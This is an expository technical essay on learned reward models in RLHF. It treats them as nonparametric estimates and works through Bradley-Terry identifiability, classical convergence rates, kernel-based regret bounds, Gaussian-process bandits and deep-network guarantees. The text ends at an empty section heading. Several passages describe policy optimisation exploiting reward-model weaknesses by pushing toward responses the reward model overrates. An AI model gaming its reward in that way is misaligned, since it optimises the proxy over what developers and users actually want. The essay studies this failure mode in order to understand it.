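# Learned reward models as nonparametric function estimates: what the framing explains about their errors and what it leaves out

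## Background: reward models and nonparametric estimation

A reward model is a function, usually a fine-tuned language model, that assigns a numerical score to a prompt and response. Developers train it on human comparisons of a limited number of responses, then use it in place of human judges to score the far larger number that a language model produces during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

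Nonparametric estimation means estimating a function without assuming a formula with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The statistician assumes only general properties, such as smoothness, and works out how fast the error falls as data accumulate. Some researchers treat reward models as estimates of this kind. In their description, people's labels are noisy readings of an unknown true reward function, r*, and the trained network, r̂, is the estimate. If that description is right, decades of theory apply to how wrong a reward model is likely to be and how many more labels would improve it.

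### How developers make a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in statistical terms. Developers start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on responses written by people. These responses are expensive to collect, and qualities like tone or safety seldom have one correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write a good one, so developers next show annotators a prompt with two responses and have them pick the better one. PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, includes a question about who is president of South Africa. One language model answered Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

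Some developers ask for rankings instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and that every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, but these are strongly correlated, and a reward model overfits if training treats them as independent. The number of labels, written n in the formulas below, can therefore overstate the amount of independent evidence.

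The reward model starts as another copy of a pretrained language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons, usually for only one pass, since more passes tend to overfit.

Last comes policy optimisation. A policy, in this setting, is the language model regarded as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Training adjusts the policy to maximise

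E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The left-hand term is the average learned reward. The other is a penalty, of strength τ, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model that came out of the fine-tuning on demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: without it the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The exact solution has a simple form,

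π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/τ),

so each response keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate this solution, but it is a good guide to the direction in which they push.

Learned reward models are now used alongside automatic checks and language models that act as judges. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that produce an evaluation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports using verifiers for tasks such as logic and code and, for tasks without a verifier, a generative reward model trained on preference pairs with a version of the usual loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models altogether for hard-to-verify tasks and replacing them with a generative one that needs only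 a small set of human annotations.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison is a choice between two things, and a reward is a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, links them. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response wins 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 it wins 88% of the time, and with a gap of 5 it wins more than 99% of the time.

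Training then fits the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). If the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 pick the same one. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that share, which happens when the rewards differ by about 1. Disagreement among annotators is therefore useful, because it determines the size of the gap between the two rewards. If all 100 had agreed, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and only the limits of the network or the training run would stop the gap from growing.

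Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Add 5 to both scores and every probability stays where it was. The added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot distinguish r* from r* + c(x), however many are collected, so the reward is identifiable only up to a constant for each prompt. This does not affect policy optimisation, because adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. But it does mean that a score of 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a score of 2 on another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) considers asking annotators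 to compare responses to different prompts, which would leave only a single constant shared by all prompts undetermined.

The size of a reward has no absolute meaning either, because reward gaps are measured in units of the noise in people's choices. If every true reward and the spread of people's errors both doubled, people would make the same choices with the same frequencies.

### Parametric and nonparametric estimates

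Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, to explain why reward models estimate a function instead of a separate score for each response. The Arena data they cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model has taken part in over 26,000 on average, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical reward-modelling dataset has only N/2, with each of its N responses appearing once. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It can learn from so few comparisons and score new responses only if the score of one response carries information about the scores of similar ones.

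The simplest way to share information is a parametric model, linear in fixed features:

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and η is a list of weights to learn. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists. Each list is long, from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3 in the figures that Liu and colleagues collect, but its length does not grow with the data. Under standard conditions, the squared error of the estimated weights falls quickly, in proportion to 1/n. However, if no weighted sum of the features equals r*, the estimate converges to some other function, and more labels only bring it closer to that function.

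Reward models in practice are not linear in fixed features, because training changes the features along with the weights. A nonparametric analysis allows more freedom. It defines the function class (the set of functions from which the learning procedure picks its estimate) by a general property, such as a bound on the slope of the functions of the features. No finite list of parameters covers such a class, and the procedure can fit finer detail as data accumulate. Sun and colleagues treat reward modelling as nonparametric logistic regression on features of this kind, and Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt work with a class defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs.

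### The classical rate and the cost of dimension

The standard way to describe such a class uses two numbers. The dimension d is how many inputs the function depends on. The smoothness s is, roughly, how many derivatives it has. With s = 1 the function cannot change faster than some fixed slope, and with s = 2 the slope itself cannot change faster than some fixed amount. (Fractional values are possible too.) Given n noisy readings of the function, the best achievable squared error, for the hardest function in the class, shrinks like

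n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

as *Conditional regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model* (2024) states it.

The exponent comes, roughly, from balancing two sources of error. Suppose we estimate the function at a point by averaging the readings within a distance h of it. The function's true values at those readings differ somewhat from its value at the point, which contributes a squared error of about h^(2s). (For s above 1, we fit a local curve instead of taking a plain average.) Noise contributes about 1/(n · h^d), because about n · h^d readings fall within that distance. Reducing h shrinks the first error but increases the second, and the two balance at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)). Substituting this value gives the rate. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no other method improves on it, and *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) starts from this result.

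The difficulty comes from h^d. If data are spread evenly over a cube of side 1, a smaller cube of side 0.1 holds a tenth of them in one dimension but one ten-billionth in ten dimensions, so in high dimension almost no point has near neighbours to learn from. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as many labels when d = 1, 11 times as many when d = 10, and 67 million times as many when d = 100. When d = 768, the length of the shortest feature list above, the factor is about 10^58.

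Reward models plainly learn something, although that last figure, taken at face value, would make reward modelling hopeless. Stronger assumptions about the function can explain this. *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression* (2026) explains that if the function is a sum of d functions, each of a single input, the error shrinks at the one-dimensional rate n^(−2s/(2s+1)) however large d is. The corresponding hope for reward models is that human preferences depend mainly on a few of the hundreds of directions in the feature space. Pretraining may well produce features for which this is true. The classical theorem doesn't show that preferences have this structure, though, so any fast rate quoted for reward models relies on some assumption of this kind.

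### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

The rate concerns error due to limited data, and a trained network has other errors besides. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the effect of imperfect training to the usual account, which gives a split into three parts. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a function f on fresh data. Let f* be the best function of all, f_F the best function in the class, f_n the function in the class that fits the n training labels best, and f̃ the function that training actually returned. Then

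L(f̃) − L(f*) = [L(f_F) − L(f*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̃) − L(f_n)].

The brackets hold, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Approximation error is the gap between the target and the best function in the class, which no amount of data removes. Estimation error comes from having finitely many noisy labels, and optimisation error comes from stopping short of the best fit. A larger class lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, so for a given number of labels, enlarging the class beyond some size increases the total error.

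Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the best possible fit, and their guarantee requires the shortfall, or optimisation error, to be small. But developers of reward models deliberately stop after one pass through the data, because fitting the labels more closely would make the model generalise worse. Stopping early leaves some optimisation error but reduces the estimation error, so the three error terms are hard to measure separately in a real network.

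All three terms also take as given f*, the function that best predicts what annotators choose. If annotators' choices differ systematically from what developers want, the sum does not include that difference.

### Prediction error and regret

The error discussed so far is prediction error, the distance between the estimate and the target, averaged over responses like those in the training data. But developers care about the quality of the resulting policy, which can be measured by regret. Regret is the true reward lost by using the policy chosen with the learned reward instead of the best policy. In the simplest case, the chosen policy is the plug-in policy, which maximises the estimated reward as if it were the true one.

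A learned reward can have small prediction error and still lead to large regret. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 possible responses, all equally common in the training data, with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learned reward is exactly right for every response except the worst, which it scores 2 instead of 0. Its mean squared error is 0.004 and it orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, so it would do very well on any ordinary test. But the plug-in policy picks the worst response every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

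The penalty for leaving the reference policy helps in this example, but how much depends on τ. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the 1,000 responses, it gives the overrated response a probability of 0.1%. The formula for the optimal policy raises this to about 0.4% with τ = 1 and to 99.5% with τ = 0.1.

A reward model can also have a large prediction error and cause no regret. If it doubles every true reward, a policy that picks the top-scoring response still picks the best one. Sun and colleagues build on this to argue that a reward model used only to find the best response must order responses correctly but can get their values wrong.

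If r̂ and r* never differ by more than ε, the regret of the plug-in policy is at most 2ε. The response it picks has a true reward at least equal to its learned reward minus ε. That learned reward is at least as high as the learned reward of the truly best response, which is at least the best true reward minus ε. The classical rate, however, bounds only the average error over the training data. Using it to bound the error everywhere requires some assumption about coverage, which is how much of the training data falls on the responses that the optimised policy will produce.

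### Two assumptions and three views

Applying any of this to human feedback takes two assumptions, and the dispute over the framing is largely about them.

The noisy oracle is the assumption that each human answer is the true reward, or a comparison based on it, disturbed only by random noise of known form. Sun and colleagues explain this assumption for the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a fixed true reward, and each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias, then picks the response that looks better. Across annotators, the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. The distribution's exact shape matters less than its centre. With a standard Gaussian instead, a reward gap of 1 would mean an 84% preference rather than 73%, but the same response would still be preferred. Centring on zero is a strong assumption because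 it requires the annotators' errors to cancel out on every pair. Liu and colleagues add that the model also assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values.

The other assumption is that the model is well-specified, meaning that the true reward lies in the function class and the noise has the assumed form. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from a population's preferences and does not presuppose a true reward. Whether the Bradley-Terry model is correctly specified then depends on those preferences, which may not fit any score, for example when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A misspecified model still yields an estimate. With enough data and good enough training, this estimate is the function in the class whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed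 choices, and its scores look just like those of a well-specified model.

On the statistical view, both assumptions hold closely enough that a reward model's errors are mostly estimation error, which shrinks with more labels at a rate set by the size of the function class. Some critics reply that human labels are systematically wrong, so adding more of them brings the estimate closer to the wrong function. Others argue that a small average error gives little protection during optimisation, because training a policy against a learned reward pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

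## The case for the framing: reward learning as kernel regression

*Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits* (Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the fullest version of the statistical view. Reward learning had already worked for text summarisation, robot locomotion and Atari games, but it was brittle, and no theory explained which behaviour to ask people about. In a 2017 experiment that the paper cites, random questions did about as well as questions chosen using earlier answers, or better. Bhatia and colleagues wanted to know which questions are best, and how the number needed depends on the sizes of the reward and policy classes. They derived a bound on regret that depends mainly on the spectral decay exponent β, a quantity from the theory of kernel spaces.

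### Kernel spaces and spectral decay

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. One common choice, which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, use as an example, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²). It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The members are weighted sums of similarities to chosen points,

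f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + c_m k(x, x_m),

together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of points. It grows when f is large and also when f changes abruptly. Suppose two responses have a similarity of 0.9. A function that scores both of them 1 can have a squared norm as low as 1.05, but one that scores them 1 and −1 needs at least 20. A limit on the norm therefore rules out functions that treat similar responses very differently.

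The word "reproducing" means that f(x) is the inner product of f with the function k(·, x). Two functions that are close in norm are therefore close at every point, which a small average error does not guarantee.

Mercer's theorem gives a second description of the same space. Every function in the space is a weighted sum of fixed functions φ₁, φ₂, …, called eigenfunctions, ordered roughly from coarse patterns to fine detail. Each φ_j has an eigenvalue μ_j, and the eigenvalues shrink as j grows. If a_j is the weight on φ_j, the squared norm is the sum of a_j²/μ_j, so a function of norm 1 has a weight of at most √μ_j on φ_j. With μ_j = j^(−2), the hundredth weight is at most 0.01. The space has infinitely many eigenfunctions, but if the eigenvalues decay quickly, a function of norm 1 can have large weights on only a few of them.

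The speed of this decay depends on smoothness and the dimension d. For the Matérn kernels, a family with an adjustable smoothness ν, the eigenvalues decay with exponent 1 + 2ν/d (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023, *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*). For ν = 2.5, the exponent is 6 in one dimension, 1.5 in ten, and barely above 1 in 768.

### Rewards and policies as functions

Older theories left either the reward or the policy simple. In a bandit problem, where a learner sees only the noisy value of each option it tries, the unknown function usually takes a short list of numbers as input. In supervised learning the learner searches a large class of functions, but it knows the loss it is minimising. In reward learning the objective is unknown and the thing to optimise, the policy, is itself a function from a large class. Bhatia and colleagues call this "doubly nonparametric". They place the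 true reward r* in one kernel space and the policies in another, so that both can be as flexible as a neural network. (Whether networks actually behave like kernels is a separate question.)

The value of a policy π under a reward r is

F(π, r) = ⟨r, Mπ⟩,

where M is a known linear map that carries policies into the reward space, and the brackets are that space's inner product. This is linear in r and in π, which sounds restrictive. The authors' defence is that the spaces may be infinite-dimensional, and that reading off f(x) is linear in f however sharply f bends as x changes. Expected reward has the same property. If a policy gives response A with probability 0.3 and response B with probability 0.7, its value is 0.3·r(A) + 0.7·r(B), which is linear in the probabilities and in the rewards. It is not linear in the weights of the language model, but the theory never refers to those. I think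 this defence is sound, and the more doubtful assumptions lie elsewhere.

### The procedure

The learner chooses n policies to ask about. For each one an oracle, such as a human expert, returns the true value plus noise,

y_i = F(π_i, r*) + ε_i,

where ε_i is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. The learner then estimates the reward by ridge regression, which means finding the r that minimises

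(1/n) Σ (y_i − F(π_i, r))² + λ‖r‖².

Finally it outputs the plug-in policy.

A larger penalty λ shrinks the estimate more strongly towards zero, which makes it steadier but more biased. Kanagawa and colleagues show that when each label is a reading of the function at one point, the ridge regression solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the labelled points, so labels spread to similar inputs. With a single labelled response x₁, the estimate for a response x is k(x, x₁)·y₁/(1 + λ). If the label y₁ is 1 and λ = 0.1, a response with similarity 0.9 to x₁ scores 0.82.

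The learner chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. In the simplest case M is diagonal, so each policy direction affects only the matching reward direction. The learner queries the J leading directions n/J times each and ignores the rest. Repeating a query averages out the noise but leaves fewer queries for other directions. When M is not diagonal, the learner computes the leading directions from M and the two spaces, then queries them in the same way.

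### Bias, variance and unqueried directions

The paper's Theorem 1 starts from the bound

E[regret] ≤ 2·E‖M*(r* − r̂)‖.

M* is the adjoint of M, and it turns an error in the reward into an effect on policies. The norm on the right is the largest error in the value of any policy of norm at most 1. This is the 2ε bound from the background section, with ε now covering every policy the learner could choose. The theorem then gives the expected square of that norm exactly:

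λ²‖M*A⁻¹r*‖² + (v/n)·tr[S_π(M*A⁻¹M)Σ(M*A⁻¹M)ᵀ], where A = MΣMᵀS_r + λI.

The term before the plus sign is the squared bias, which comes from shrinking the estimate, and the term after it is the variance, which comes from noise in the answers. Σ is the covariance of the queries, the average of ππᵀ over the policies queried, and it measures how much querying went in each direction. S_r and S_π only rescale each direction by its inverse eigenvalue. A is therefore the sum of the information collected about each direction and the penalty λ.

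In the diagonal case the formula splits into one piece per direction. Let q_j be the share of queries spent on direction j and r_j the size of the true reward in that direction, both measured in units of norm. Let z_j be the value that a policy of norm 1 in direction j earns from a reward of norm 1 in the same direction. Direction j then contributes

z_j²r_j²·[λ/(q_j z_j² + λ)]² + (v/n)·q_j z_j⁴/(q_j z_j² + λ)².

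With z_j = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bracket is 0.09 if a tenth of the queries go to direction j, so shrinkage removes 9% of the true component. If no queries go there, the bracket is 1 and the estimate misses the whole component. The error is then z_j²r_j² however many queries the learner makes in other directions, because the directions are orthogonal and answers about one give no information about another. The theorem accounts for coverage through this bracket, and the query rule is there to provide that coverage.

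### How fast regret falls

Write ζ_j for z_j², and suppose it decays as j^(−β). The directions the learner ignores then contribute a squared error of at most about J^(−β). Each direction it does query receives n/J answers, so it has a variance of about J/n, and J of them together contribute J²/n. A suitable λ keeps the remaining bias no larger than J^(−β). The two errors balance at J = n^(1/(β+2)), which leaves a squared error of order

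n^(−β/(β+2)).

With β = 0.75 and 4,096 queries, for example, the rule covers about 21 directions and asks about each some 200 times.

Regret falls at this same rate when the learner may choose any policy in the unit ball, the set of all policies of norm at most 1 (Corollary 1). This is possible because the ball is round. The best policy points in the direction of M*r* and the plug-in policy in the direction of M*r̂. If the angle between them is θ, the plug-in policy loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of the best value, or about θ²/2 for small θ. An angle of 0.1 radians loses only 0.5%. If the policy set has corners, a small error can switch the choice to a very different policy. For general policy sets, the paper can therefore bound regret only by the error itself, not its square, and the rate becomes n^(−β/(2(β+2))).

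The difference is large in practice. This is how many times more queries it takes to halve each bound:

| β | Unit ball | General policy set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 512 | about 262,000 |
| 0.75 | 13 | about 160 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

Language models belong in the right-hand column, if anywhere. Their policies are probability distributions, which are never negative, so they can't form a ball, which would contain the negative of each of its members.

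Even for the unit ball, the faster rate does not always hold. Its proof divides by the norm of M*r̂, which the corollary treats as a constant. If r* lay entirely in the first direction the learner ignored, the plug-in policy would earn no reward and the regret would be about √ζ_J, which is of order n^(−β/(2(β+2))), the slower rate. The faster rate applies when coarse directions account for a fair part of the true reward.

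The paper also gives the faster rate inconsistently, as n^(−β/(β+1)) in Section 4.3 and as n^(−β/(β+2)) in the introduction and Corollary 1. The derivation supports the second version. With β = 0.75, halving the bound takes 13 times as many queries under that version, compared with 5 times as many under the first.

### Why a larger reward class can make learning easier

Corollary 1 breaks β into three parts,

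β = β_π + β_M − β_r,

which are the decay exponents of the policy space, the map M and the reward space. (Proposition 1 in the same paper squares the singular values of M, which would count β_M twice. This makes no difference when M is the identity.) The bound shrinks with more queries only if β is positive.

A faster decay means a smaller class, so a smaller policy class makes β larger and learning faster. That is unsurprising, because the learner has less to search. But β_r enters with a minus sign, so a *larger* reward class also makes learning faster. Bhatia and colleagues explain that in a larger class more reward functions share similar best policies. (They add in brackets that β_r increases as the class grows, but under their own definitions it decreases.)

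For example, let M be the identity and β_π = 1.75. Enlarging the reward class by lowering β_r from 1 to 0.5 raises β from 0.75 to 1.25. The maximum reward for a policy in the hundredth direction, z₁₀₀, drops from 0.18 to 0.06. Mistakes about fine detail now matter less, and halving the unit-ball bound takes 6 times as many queries instead of 13 times as many.

However, this result depends on holding M and the policy space fixed. F uses the reward space's inner product, which divides by μ_{r,j}, so enlarging the reward space also changes the weight F gives each direction. If F is the ordinary average of the reward over responses, as it is for a language model, M has to cancel that division. When the two spaces share eigenfunctions, ζ_j is then the product μ_{π,j}·μ_{r,j}, and a larger reward space makes learning slower, as in classical statistics. It also makes learning slower in the paper's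 own application to bandits, where ζ_j equals μ_{r,j}. So the surprising result is correct within the framework but gives no reason to expect that a larger reward space makes human preferences easier to learn.

### The simulation

Bhatia and colleagues tested the faster rate on artificial data. They set M to the identity and gave the policy and reward spaces eigenvalues of j^(−1.75) and j^(−1), so that β = 0.75. They drew the true reward at random from the unit ball of the reward space and added Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to each answer. They raised the number of queries, n, from 256 to 4,096 and averaged the results over 10 runs. The theory predicts that regret falls as n^(−0.27). The fitted exponent was −0.28, and regret roughly halved as the number of queries grew sixteenfold.

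They also varied the dimension of the spaces from 32 to 8,192 at four sample sizes. Regret levelled off as the dimension grew, which agrees with the claim that it depends on decay rather than the raw number of dimensions.

These results are good evidence that the algebra is right and that the bound is not very loose for problems of this kind. They also favour the exponent in Corollary 1 over the 0.43 that section 4.3 would give. They are not evidence about people, because the reward, the noise and the eigenvalues all came from the model under test. The paper suggests that the match hints at a bound no method can beat in the worst case. I find that less convincing, because a randomly drawn reward is a typical case and the worst case may be harder.

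### The comparison with Gaussian-process bandits

A Gaussian process models the unknown function as random, with the kernel as its covariance. Its average prediction after seeing the data equals the kernel ridge regression estimate when λ is the noise variance divided by n. This equivalence lets us compare the framework with a large literature on bandits.

The standard algorithm there is GP-UCB, from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). It is adaptive, and at each step it queries the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted value plus a multiple of the uncertainty. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the original analysis of GP-UCB gives a regret bound of order n^(−(β−1)/(2(β+1))) in their power-law setting. That bound does not shrink for β of 1 or less, while theirs shrinks for every positive β. They believed their algorithm was better,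 not just easier to analyse.

Later work has weakened this claim. Whitehouse and colleagues showed that, with a better choice of λ, GP-UCB's total regret over T queries grows more slowly than T for Matérn kernels, so the average regret goes to zero. With ν = 2.5 in ten dimensions, their bound grows as T^0.90, compared with T^0.97 for the bound that Bhatia and colleagues derive. SupKernelUCB, a more complicated algorithm in Bhatia and colleagues' comparison table, achieves T^0.83. The bandit result of Bhatia and colleagues also needs queries along the kernel's leading directions, which are generally mixtures of many points, but a bandit query is a single point.

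Choosing queries without looking at the answers has held up much better. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method that always queries the point where the model is most uncertain. This uncertainty depends on where the earlier queries were, not on their answers. After the last query, the method outputs the point with the highest estimate. Its regret falls as √(γ_n/n), up to logarithmic factors, where γ_n is the most information that n queries can yield about the function. For the two common kernels with known lower bounds, no method can do substantially better.

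Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, explain why adaptive methods are harder to analyse. If an algorithm picks its next query because an earlier answer happened to be high, the queries become correlated with the noise, and valid confidence intervals have to be wider. To avoid this, the paper splits each answer into two copies, adding artificial Gaussian noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. The copies have independent errors, so the algorithm can use one to choose queries and the other to compute confidence intervals. This gives an adaptive method near-optimal regret bounds too. Takeno et al. also note that methods that ignore the answers when choosing queries often perform worse in practice.

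The best support for the framing comes from a lower bound. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) proves that for essentially any continuous kernel, the worst-case total regret of every algorithm after T queries is at least of order √(Tγ_T/log T). The best known algorithms come within logarithmic factors of this. The proof uses an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold proportional to the noise variance divided by T, so more directions count as queries accumulate. In the power-law setting of Bhatia and colleagues, about n^(1/(β+1)) directions are active after n queries, which is only about 100 for a million queries with β = 2. If the eigenvalues for human preferences decay like this, a reward model with billions of parameters could still be learnable from a modest number of labels.

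### What the theorems assume

Several assumptions stand between these theorems and a reward model in use.

- The learner knows M, both kernel spaces and their leading directions. Without them it could not work out what to ask. Nobody has such a list for human preferences over text.
- The model is well-specified, with a true reward of norm 1 in the known class. The bounds therefore have no term for approximation error.
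- The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every query, so the theorems do not cover errors that annotators share.
- The policy set satisfies a regularity condition: for each direction the learner wants to query, the set contains a policy pointing along it. Probability distributions will usually fail this, since most directions are positive on some responses and negative on others. The authors mention that the condition could be relaxed, but leave bounds without it as an open question.
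- The learner can find the exact maximiser of the estimated reward, with no penalty for leaving a reference policy.
- The oracle gives a numerical score to a whole policy. An annotator would have to rate a model's average behaviour on a fixed scale instead of comparing two responses.

Other researchers have begun to relax the last of these. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) estimates rewards in a kernel space from the actions people choose, using logistic regression followed by ridge regression. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, extends the theory of query design to questions in which people judge a list of items.

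## Extending the case to comparisons and deep networks

Bhatia and colleagues proved their bounds for kernels and numerical scores, but developers train deep networks on comparisons. Two papers extended the statistical view to this setting. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper discussed above, proved that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true reward up to an additive constant. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also bounded the regret. Both papers describe the true reward by its smoothness s and number of inputs d, as the classical theory does.

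### One network for both responses

In the setting of Sun and colleagues, a fixed language model turns each prompt-response pair into an embedding, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. A network f turns the embedding into a score. If Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ are the embeddings for two responses, the predicted probability that response 1 wins is σ(f(Ψ₁) − f(Ψ₂)). The network uses ReLU units, whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line.

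Bos and Schmidt-Hieber had worked out in 2022 how fast such networks learn class probabilities. One could apply their theorem to comparisons by joining the two embeddings into one list of 2d numbers and treating "response 1 wins" and "response 2 wins" as two classes. But the resulting network would not be a reward model, because it takes pairs and has no score for a single response. It might also give the same response a 70% chance of winning when it comes first in the list and 60% when it comes second. And its error would shrink at the rate for 2d inputs. With s = 2, halving the classical squared error takes 11 times as many labels for ten inputs but 64 times as many for twenty.

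Sun and colleagues therefore considered only networks that score both responses with the same weights. They had to redo the step of the proof that measures the size of the function class by its covering number, the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a distance δ of one of them. A small change in f changes the predicted log-probabilities by at most twice as much, so a cover for the scoring networks also gives one for the pairwise predictions. The pairwise class is then hardly larger than the class of scoring networks, and the rate depends on d.

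The theorem has four conditions:

- The true reward has smoothness s.
- Near-certain choices are rare. The share of pairs in which one of the responses has a chance of t or less is at most C·t^a, for some a between 0 and 1.
- No weight in the network exceeds 1 in size, most weights are zero, and the network grows with n at a prescribed rate.
- Training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The allowed shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the bound.

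Under these conditions the error in the predicted probabilities falls, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the network's depth, as

n^(−(1+a)s/((1+a)s+d)).

The error here is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with a cap on the log-ratio, so one overconfident prediction cannot make it infinite. With a = 1, the exponent is the classical one. For s = 2 and d = 20, halving the error takes 64 times the data if a = 1 and 2,048 times if a = 0. A bounded reward always meets the condition on near-certain choices with a = 1, but C can be large. If two responses can differ in reward by up to 10, C may have to be about 22,000.

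A small error in the estimated probabilities can become a large error in the rewards. Sun and colleagues convert probability error to reward error by dividing by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. This multiplies the error by 4 for evenly matched responses and by about 150 for a reward gap of 5. When annotators nearly always agree, their choices show which response is better but reveal little about how much better it is. The paper concludes that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

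### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues' earlier argument that finding the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly, not scoring them accurately, applies directly to best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues therefore propose training for order consistency, which means agreement between the reward model and the annotator on the order of a pair of responses.

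They assume that an annotator picks the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the gap is large. This makes order consistency a sensible goal. If the label on every pair is right more often than wrong, the ordering that agrees best with a very large number of labels is the true one, even if many individual labels are wrong. (If most annotators get the same pairs wrong, the same reasoning leads to the wrong order.)

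The paper's formal guarantee is much weaker than this argument. It applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. The simulated annotators in the paper's experiments err on 5% to 38% of pairs, and at 38% even the true reward would agree with only 62% of the labels. Even when the model agrees with 99% of the labels, the result guarantees the correct order for no more than 60% of pairs.

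Policy optimisation with a penalty also depends on the gaps between scores, not just their order. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, and let τ = 1. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy gives the best response a probability of 67%. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same but that probability rises to 99.98%.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments on six language models, using an existing reward model both to simulate the annotators and to supply the true reward. They compared Bradley-Terry networks with ordinary classifiers that take one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The tests used best-of-N sampling with N = 500, where only the order of the scores matters. The classifiers generally did better, and the Bradley-Terry networks were ahead only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.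 This supports the claim that choosing among samples does not require the Bradley-Terry formula. The experiments cannot support the noisy-oracle assumption that annotators judge by a true reward and make only random errors, because the simulated annotators were built to behave that way.

Comparing responses to different prompts also gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. In one test, the researchers sampled ten responses per prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking, and the resulting reward models often failed to improve on the language model. When they paired the best response with the worst, mixing prompts helped much less. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is large, which makes it easier to learn the order of the responses. But the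 convergence theorem implies that large gaps make the size of the reward hard to estimate, so which pairs annotators should compare depends on whether the developer needs reward values or only an order.

### Maximum likelihood with a deep network

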